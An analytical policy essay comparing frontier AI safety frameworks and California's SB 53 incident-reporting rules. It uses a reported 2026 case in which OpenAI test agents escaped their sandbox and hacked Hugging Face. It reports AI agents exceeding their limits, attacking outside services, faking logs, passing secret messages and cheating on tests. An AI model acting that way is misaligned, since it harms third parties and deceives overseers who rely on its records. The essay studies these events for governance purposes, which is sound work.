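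In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it placed at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI then failed to apply safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These were safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour by the model itself such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

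OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked such autonomy, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

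Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

Under OpenAI's reading, the duty to add safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, a capability the company could assess only with substitute tests and expert opinion. Long-range autonomy was one of the research topics for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations, and the company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure it. A company that put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, as OpenAI later did with Astra, might have added the safeguards anyway.

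The dispute shows how SB 53 can make a company's own definitions enforceable. California would have to prove that OpenAI had promised a particular step for models at a particular level, that GPT-5.3-Codex was at that level, and that OpenAI had skipped the step. It would not have to prove that the model could kill more than 50 people. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face incident, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition.

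A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. Since May, OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its RSP. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would no longer automatically breach the document that California enforces, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still be illegal. The governance framework also contains fewer commitments that a regulator could check. The Midas Project could point to particular safeguards for a High model, but OpenAI now commits to applying "appropriate" ones.

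## Meta's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic sort models mainly by capability and say little about how a test result connects to a number of deaths. Meta and Google DeepMind explain more of that connection, and they appear to work in opposite directions. Meta names a disaster and then asks whether a model could help cause it, while Google DeepMind sets levels of ability and then tests whether a model has reached them.

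### Meta's outcome-led method

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) described its approach as "outcomes-led". Unlike an outcome-based definition in law, Meta's method also specified the routes to the harm. It had four steps, shown here with one of the company's cyber examples:

1. Name a catastrophic outcome to prevent, such as the fully automated compromise of a large company's well-protected network.
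2. Write threat scenarios that could produce the outcome. In this one, an AI system breaks in and holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets, quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such work.
3. Identify the capabilities that each scenario needs, such as solving complex hacking exercises as well as a professional can.
4. Test the model for those capabilities and, if it has them, judge whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario.

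Meta's four criteria for choosing outcomes closely resembled the ones OpenAI adopted two months later. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "New" meant that people could not already achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools. In 2025, Meta's list included only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta did not specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount for any outcome. Its example of a network break-in is not strictly a harm, since the loss might be $1 million at one company and $5 billion at another.

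### What "uniquely enables" excludes

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model reached the critical level only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a strict version of the legal but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

Like the similar condition in Anthropic's original policy, the test excludes a model that only speeds up an attack. It also excludes a model that has an equally capable rival. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and criminals use one to shut down a hospital network. The criminals could have used the other, so neither model uniquely enables the attack. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" avoids this result, because a model can contribute to a harm even when a substitute is available.

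How much the test excludes also depends on how narrowly the company describes the scenario. Criminals already hold large companies to ransom without AI, so no model is essential to that. But a model might be essential to extorting a well-defended company for a tenth of the usual cost. Meta wrote cost and speed into its scenarios, which made the test less strict than the definition suggests.

Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a scenario if it could not mitigate the risk. It also promised not to release a model that gave only "significant uplift" until safeguards had reduced the risk, so the uniqueness test did not govern every decision.

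Under an unusual exception to the critical level, Meta could add a new scenario to the framework and move the model down a level if it found that some other barrier still stood between the original scenario and the catastrophe. There is some logic to this, since a plan with a missing step may not hurt anyone. But it let Meta change the threshold after learning that its model had reached it.

### Meta's revision of 2026

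Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, keeps the four steps but changes the main test. A model now reaches the high level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, meaning that the model is "a material factor" in the outcome. This is very close to California's standard. Meta also adopted the 10^26 computing threshold as one way to identify a frontier model. SB 53, which had taken effect three months earlier, probably influenced these changes, though Meta does not attribute them to the law.

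Meta has dropped the sentence about "this particular model" and kept "uniquely enable" only as one of two criteria for the critical level. A model meets the other criterion if its continued development, before any release, would contribute substantially to a scenario.

The baseline has changed too. In 2025, the "existing tools and resources" that Meta used for comparison could include older AI models. Now Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger still counts as new even if a rival's chatbot already poses it. (Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't, still gives the comparison group existing AI models. Such a study could therefore understate the risk by Meta's new standard.)

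Meta softened the wording of the consequences, changing "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the revision, called it "more rigorous" and did not mention this change, although the framework's change log records it. The new test is certainly wider. The softer wording may matter less than it seems to, because the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once safeguards had lowered the risk.

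Meta's cyber outcomes now refer to actual harm, "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", though still without figures. But when Meta added loss of control, it departed from its outcome-based method and in effect used a pathway-based definition. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, both of which would occur before anyone was hurt. Meta explains that many of the harms may not be reasonably foreseeable, so it monitors the controls that many paths to catastrophe would have to get past, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if those controls failed.

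### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, the company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. For example, if criminals can already manage three stages of an attack by themselves, the critical level would presumably require only the abilities needed for the remaining stages.

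Google DeepMind therefore also starts with outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that most developers' frameworks describe some analysis of this kind. The main difference between the two companies is that Google DeepMind turns the result of this analysis into a capability level, while Meta keeps the outcome and the scenario as its threshold.

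Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
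| Harmful manipulation | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None |
| AI research and misalignment | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities at about the same cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

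Google DeepMind's misuse levels depend on expected harm, unlike SB 53's casualty test. But it doesn't define "severe" or "significant", so an outsider cannot calculate where either level begins. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, much as Meta now does.

The company also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before external release.

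Google DeepMind's list of domains has changed since version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added recommendations for protecting model weights from theft. By November 2025, when the company published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covered harmful manipulation, with misalignment as an exploratory addition. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and gave it the tracked level in the table. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgment. That criticism applies especially to "severe", since Google DeepMind both defines the word and decides whether its own model meets the definition.

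### Manipulation and misalignment

Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse and calls its critical level exploratory. To reach that level, a model must change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". A chatbot that talked millions of savers into emptying their bank accounts could qualify. Large numbers of false articles written by a model might not, because the readers would never interact with the model. The manipulation category in the EU's Code of Practice has no such limit.

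Google DeepMind recommends against costly security measures for manipulative models because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself. The same reasoning tends to exclude manipulation from Meta's framework altogether, because that framework covers only outcomes that are immediate or irremediable. Meta has no manipulation category and leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes.

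A model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment when it can discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and can also get around basic oversight. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from its internal use of the model. It can accept the risk despite these abilities if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

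One of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels for AI research is defined by an outcome. A model reaches it when people have used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially sped up as a result. Google DeepMind can confirm this only after it has happened, so this level lacks the main advantage of defining risk by capability, which is that a developer can test for the capability before the outcome occurs.

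### The same cyberattack under both methods

Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down the computer systems of a national hospital chain, which would cause $3 billion in losses. The group has a 1% chance of success without AI, 5% with models already on the market, and 6% with a developer's new model. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Comparison | What the new model adds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
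| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools, including rival models | 1 percentage point | Not uniquely enabling, and probably not significant uplift, so Meta releases it |
| Meta, 2026 | No general-purpose AI | 5 percentage points | Arguably a material factor, so Meta must add safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | No generative AI | 0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million of expected harm | Critical level reached, if $150 million is "severe" |
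| Google DeepMind, release decision | Rival models can count | 0.01 × $3 billion = $30 million of expected harm | Release possible with weaker safeguards |

The last row comes from the rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Rival models can therefore affect whether the remaining risk is judged acceptable, but not whether a model reaches the critical level.

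This is sensible for a single company, because withholding its model would prevent very little harm. But if five developers in turn each raise the group's chance of success by one percentage point, and each compares its model only with the latest rival's, every release looks minor even though the total chance rises from 1% to 6%.

The two methods can also give different ratings to a model that is good at parts of an attack but cannot carry out a whole one. Meta begins with simple hacking exercises. It rates a model moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each. Meta gives better models harder tests in realistic networks. It says a high rating depends on "reliable and consistent success" in these tests, but its example requires only one complete, undetected break-in within ten attempts.

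Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how this worked for a real model. Muse Spark solved 79% of the exercises in Cybench, a public benchmark, within ten attempts. In tests by an outside company, it solved 19 of 27 isolated attack tasks but failed all ten scenarios that required a complete attack across several machines. Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate.

Meta acknowledged in the same report that reliable performance on individual stages could help attackers who manage the rest themselves. This possibility matters more under Google DeepMind's critical level, which depends on the added harm and does not require the model to complete the attack. If the hospital attackers were skilled but stuck on one stage, a model like Muse Spark might be all the help they needed. Under its own framework, Meta can also consider whether a model automates a stage where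 attackers usually get stuck, so the two frameworks differ partly in emphasis.

By July, Meta had a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta could not rule out that the model posed a high cyber risk before safeguards, so it added them and released the model, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Yet Gemini scored higher on ExploitGym, one of the cyber benchmarks in Meta's report, with 1.4% to Muse Spark 1.1's 0.8%. These scores are only weak evidence that Meta's method is stricter, because both are close to zero and the companies based their ratings on different tests. The comparison does show that "high" at Meta and "critical" at Google DeepMind are not interchangeable.

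### The case for each starting point

Meta argues that thresholds based on outcomes last longer than those based on capabilities. Capability tests can become too easy within months. For example, Muse Spark solved 65% of Cybench on the first attempt, and its successor solved 93%. Starting from outcomes also helps a developer avoid treating every useful skill as a threat. Security teams, for instance, need models that find software flaws so that they can fix those flaws.

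Thinking about harm first can also reveal routes that a list of technical skills would miss. One of Meta's cyber outcomes is heavy losses from fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale. If a model cheated 20,000 people out of $100,000 each, they would lose $2 billion without anyone hacking a computer. Google DeepMind's critical level, which concerns "high impact cyber attacks", might not apply. (SB 53 might not apply either, since 20,000 separate frauds are probably not a single incident.)

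The best argument for basing thresholds on capabilities is that a developer can test for them before any harm occurs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that capability thresholds had become the most common kind for biosafety and, like Koessler and her co-authors, considered them less direct but more practical than risk thresholds. Meta's practice supports this argument, since its July report described its high-risk threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities". However carefully a company describes a disaster, it still has to base its release decision on test scores.

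Both methods can also miss a disaster that nobody wrote a scenario for. Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. A power grid is such a system, and Google DeepMind has no critical capability level for a model that misjudges electricity demand.

Meta comes closer to covering the blackout that killed 80 people. Among the risks it is still studying, it lists large-scale death, injury or property damage "resulting from the operation of physical systems", which could cover the blackout. But the threat scenario that follows involves machines such as drone swarms that injure people or destroy infrastructure, and Meta's discussion of power grids concerns malicious AI and attacks by outsiders. Meta could add a scenario in which an honest mistake makes the grid fail, without changing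 the outcome it lists.

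## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, regulators had a real event to classify, unlike the invented grid blackout. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. During the test, they left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

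About 700 agents took part, according to the local news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to the test. No one was physically injured, and the known financial harm was limited.

The agents ran on at least two models, and the difference between them matters legally. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, during the incident. Another, an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, did most of the damage.

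California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. For the most part, though, it already required the company to assess and manage the kind of risk that the incident revealed.

### California's four reporting categories

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, applies SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident to the attack. New York and Illinois use the same four categories.

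The categories for stolen or altered model weights and for loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, so neither applies, although the loss-of-control category otherwise describes the event well. If the attack had injured even one person, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it had nothing to report.

The next category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Arnold and Llerena read it as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused far less harm than that. On a looser reading, the risk must be catastrophic but the resulting harm can be small. A regulator could then argue that a far worse autonomous attack was already a foreseeable and material risk, and that Hugging Face suffered a minor version of it. But this reading would make many small autonomous hacks reportable, which is hard to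 reconcile with the legislature's efforts to narrow the bill.

That leaves deception, which has three conditions.

To meet the definition, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and the models might just have used every available means of finishing the task. The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations to which OpenAI had given limited access, published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local's account, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on those logs to see what their models are doing, so faking them looks like deceiving the developer.

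The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena reply that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers to the deception.

Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage from an autonomous agent, and that a break-in with limited harm is far from mass injury. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

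The Act doesn't specify the baseline for the increase. The risk was plainly higher than OpenAI had believed in June, but the actual risk may not have changed since then, because the attack did not make the models more capable. The word "demonstrates" supports using OpenAI's earlier belief as the baseline, since an event can demonstrate a danger that already existed. A developer that would rather not file a report can still argue that the baseline is the actual earlier risk.

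Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to this category. Governments want incident reports partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer and whether the public is in more danger, but under SB 53 the developer must answer both questions before it has a duty to report.

It is also unclear whether the Act applied to the internal model. The Act's reporting duty covers only frontier models, and LawAI notes that no public data confirms whether the internal model was trained with enough computing power to count as one.

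### The state's answer

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings, which might have changed his view of whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Even then, it would have been unclear whether the attack met the condition about catastrophic risk.

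A spokesperson for the office separately told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, and the limit is sensible, because the state's AI safety officials would learn little from the theft of an AI company's payroll records. But the AI itself carried out the Hugging Face attack, and nobody had chosen the target for it.

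The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack, because it did not require loss of control to cause death or injury, or deception to involve increased catastrophic risk. The legislature added both conditions that September.

A mandatory report would not have told the state much anyway. As LawAI explains, a developer only has to say when the incident happened and why it counts, note any internal use of the model, and add a "short and plain" description. The California Legislature also exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so the public would have seen only an annual summary of all incidents together. OpenAI's voluntary account contained far more. (Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since the state's portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also accepts them from members of the public.)

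### A covered risk without a reportable event

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits the attack much better than its list of incidents does. The attack arguably followed two of the definition's pathways: the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they had evaded their developer's control. It also happened during internal use, which the definition covers. If OpenAI could foresee a material risk that such an attack would do more than $1 billion of damage, its framework had to address that risk, and the company had to send summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use to the state.

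The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. But they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests that the legislature mainly expected incidents to happen after a model's release.

The duty to summarise risk assessments could partly make up for this, since it applies before release and before any harm. However, LawAI points out that a developer has to send only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing risks less carefully.

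California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not require a court to decide whether the risk was catastrophic. The Los Angeles Times quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court agreed, that would strengthen the argument that the risk was also "foreseeable" under SB 53.

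The complaint also gives some idea of how many events the reporting system may be missing. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were not 80 cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. SB 53 required OpenAI to report an event only if it injured someone or met the strict test for deception.

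### Would SB 1047 have applied?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

SB 1047 required reports of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by one of four means. The Hugging Face incident easily fits two of them, because the models did something other than what a user had asked for and the technical controls that should have isolated them failed.

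The increase in risk is harder to establish. Hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills were attacking a real company without supervision. A cyberattack or crime that did $500 million of damage was presumably more likely during those days than while the agents were locked in a test environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents attacked only to get the answers to a test, and that putting those answers at risk did not make critical harm more likely. But the bill set no minimum for the increase, and nobody could be sure what the agents would do next. Wiener is probably right that the event would have been reportable, provided the models were expensive enough to be "covered models", but whether they were is also not public.

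New York repealed the first version of its RAISE Act about four months before the attack. That version would have fit the attack even better, since it required only that an incident provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". OpenAI came close to conceding that the attack provided such evidence when it described the attack as a warning shot.

A report about the attack might not have reached California much sooner than the public announcement. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face's announcement. An earlier report about the escape could have been more useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If the company knew enough then to reasonably believe that its controls had critically failed, California could have received a report weeks before the agents reached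 Hugging Face.

The bill might not have prevented the attack. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped an internal test. But it also required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that mandatory audits and additional safety measures could have helped prevent such incidents. That is plausible, but it depends on what the auditors would have examined and whether OpenAI would have followed their advice.

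Both bills covered the risk, since SB 1047 also listed autonomous crimes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The important difference is in their reporting rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that made a catastrophe more likely, while SB 53 mostly requires them to report events that have already hurt someone.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but it is not clear that the AI Act required it to.

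The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of result, and LawAI considers only one, serious harm to property, a plausible match for the attack. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody died, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. But "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack did no physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

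The Commission's wider reading covers the attack because it adds "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list. LawAI finds several signs that the breach was serious: the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from each other, hundreds of them took part, and some falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI had also promised to report such breaches by signing the EU's Code of Practice.

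The rules apply most clearly to models on the EU market, so it is less clear that they cover the internal model, which was not on any market. LawAI therefore relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Both the Act and the Code cover models that lead to harm "indirectly". Once Sol had triggered the reporting duty, a report containing the "relevant information" would also have to discuss the internal model.

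This argument works, but it depends on an accident of timing. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, or if the agents had broken into Hugging Face before Sol's release on 9 July, the same attack might have fallen outside the Act. (Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, which would have covered Sol even then.)

OpenAI did not report the May incident at RubyGems to the AI Office. Its agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to the registry, and some of these tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence, and each of the three doubts gives OpenAI an argument:

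- **Property.** Unwanted packages waste the registry's resources and its maintainers' time, but they do no physical damage.
- **Cybersecurity breach.** Publishing packages on a registry that is open to contributors may be abuse without being a break-in. If the attempts to steal credentials failed, they were only near misses.
- **Unreleased models.** Sol had not been released in May. If the agents ran only on models that were not yet on the EU market, OpenAI could say that the duty did not apply.

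None of these arguments is frivolous, but the AI Office is supposed to learn about systemic risks from these reports. OpenAI's agents had acted against an outside service about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and a report in May would have given the Office an early warning. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August, so the companies' later decisions will better show how they interpret it.

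Cyber offence and loss of control are two of the Code's four specified risks, so OpenAI had promised to assess both for every model the Code covers. But an unreleased model that never reaches the EU market may be outside these rules too.

### A near miss of what?

Most proposals to fix these laws would extend reporting to near misses, but people use the term differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have resulted in harm but did not. The Hugging Face attack does not fit that definition because it did some harm to a company, though by SB 53's standards it was a near miss of a much larger disaster.

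US federal agencies used a different threshold in voluntary guidance published on 16 October. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Hugging Face attack was a full incident under this definition, and would have been one even if the agents had done nothing after reaching the internet, because the definition does not require harm. A near miss is an event that created only a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An example might be an agent finding an unguarded route to the internet that an engineer closes before the agent uses it.

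A statute that requires reports of near misses has to specify whether it covers near misses of a billion-dollar disaster, which are rare, or of a control incident, which could happen weekly in a large laboratory.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the main argument for collecting reports of near misses, which is that they can reveal failures that repeatedly almost happen, while an accident shows only what failed once. A body of reports could also show which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Knowing which behaviours rarely lead to harm would help developers too, since it could justify dropping precautions that achieve little.

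One objection is that there could be too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, in one case by presenting a screenshot of a fake app instead of updating the real one. If every such trick counted as a near miss of loss of control, the Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of reports about models gaming their tests and might miss an important one. The federal agencies limit what counts with the words "significant" and "uninstructed". They also exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

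Hoefer raises a different problem, that a candid report is useful to people who want to sue. It records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control. A company that expects its count to be used against it has a reason to count less carefully. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. LawAI suggests something similar for the EU, with aviation as a model. The protection would need limits, because a developer should not be able to escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it.

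### The proposed amendments

OpenAI proposed its own amendment to SB 53 on 21 August. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get a model past an outside organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to keep models from getting around a developer's internal security.

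This would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. But the wording follows that incident very closely. Because of the "and", it would not cover an agent that shut down a water company's pumps without reading any confidential data. The post is also more about monitoring than reporting, so the state would need a separate rule to ensure it learned what the monitors found. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was almost over and the changes might not pass in time.

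On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. One proposal under consideration was to widen the list of reportable events to cover losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The order did not change the definition itself.

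LawAI responded with detailed recommendations. Developers would have to report four kinds of event whether or not harm resulted:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of an unreleased model's weights
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

They would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, within the categories of catastrophic risk or through automated AI research. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, so the doubt about how much computing power went into the internal model would no longer matter.

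LawAI chose these events because people can observe them. A developer can usually tell whether its model attacked another company's servers, but not whether the attack demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI covers near misses with a catch-all, which would require developers to report them and any other incident that in their own opinion bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Because this duty depends on the developer's own opinion, a developer would know what it has to report, but the state would find it very hard to prove a violation.

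The table applies three of these texts to real and hypothetical events. Developers would monitor for what OpenAI's wording covers and report what LawAI's list covers. The federal guidance is voluntary.

| Event | OpenAI's wording | LawAI's list | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems packages | Probably, because some tried to steal credentials | Probably, as an autonomous cyberattack | Probably |
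| A model under test sends police a false tip | No | Only if it got around a control, or the developer thinks it matters | Probably |
| A spy steals an unreleased model's weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No, because a person did it |
| Grid mistake, 80 deaths | No | Yes, as disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not |

The blackout in the last row is probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. With LawAI's amendments, a frontier developer whose model caused it would have to report it but would still have no duty to plan for it. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the law covered the risk but not the event.

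### Over-reporting and cost

LawAI's list is less objective than it sounds. "Circumvention of its developer's controls" could describe both an escape from a sealed test environment and a model editing a file it was told to leave alone. On the wider reading, large developers might have to report such episodes constantly, because they run huge numbers of agents.

LawAI also recommends letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, so that the law can cover new kinds of incident. The office could presumably also publish guidance on what counts as circumvention. But a power only to add categories will not reduce over-reporting. In their July commentary, Arnold and Llerena expected some events to become less important to report once people understood them, which is a reason to let the office remove categories too.

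The current form of report takes very little work, so the state can require reports on a fairly wide range of events. OpenAI could have filed a short description of each of its 80 or so losses of control with little effort for a company of its size, and a state office could have read them all. More detailed reports would take more work. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest periodic reports for most events, with rapid notice only for the most severe. If an urgent report would distract the people dealing with an incident, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

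Monitoring is much more expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

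The objection that regulation protects incumbents from competition is somewhat persuasive against mandatory monitoring, but less so against wider reporting. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to companies that train frontier models, and very few start-ups can afford the 10^26 operations that this takes. LawAI's proposal would extend the duty to those companies' smaller models without applying it to any new companies.

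A reporting duty requires some monitoring, because a developer cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would also stop a company from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents.

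### Where the amendments stand

The state agencies completed their report on time, and Governor Newsom of California released it on 18 November. The report calls for wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline. Newsom's announcement links these recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, but it does not give a new definition of a critical safety incident.

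The choice of definition matters more than the deadline. If the legislature adopted the 48-hour limit without changing the four categories, a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably still not be reportable. Widening the categories would also make a short deadline harder to meet, since a developer might have two days to decide whether an odd test result was a loss of control.

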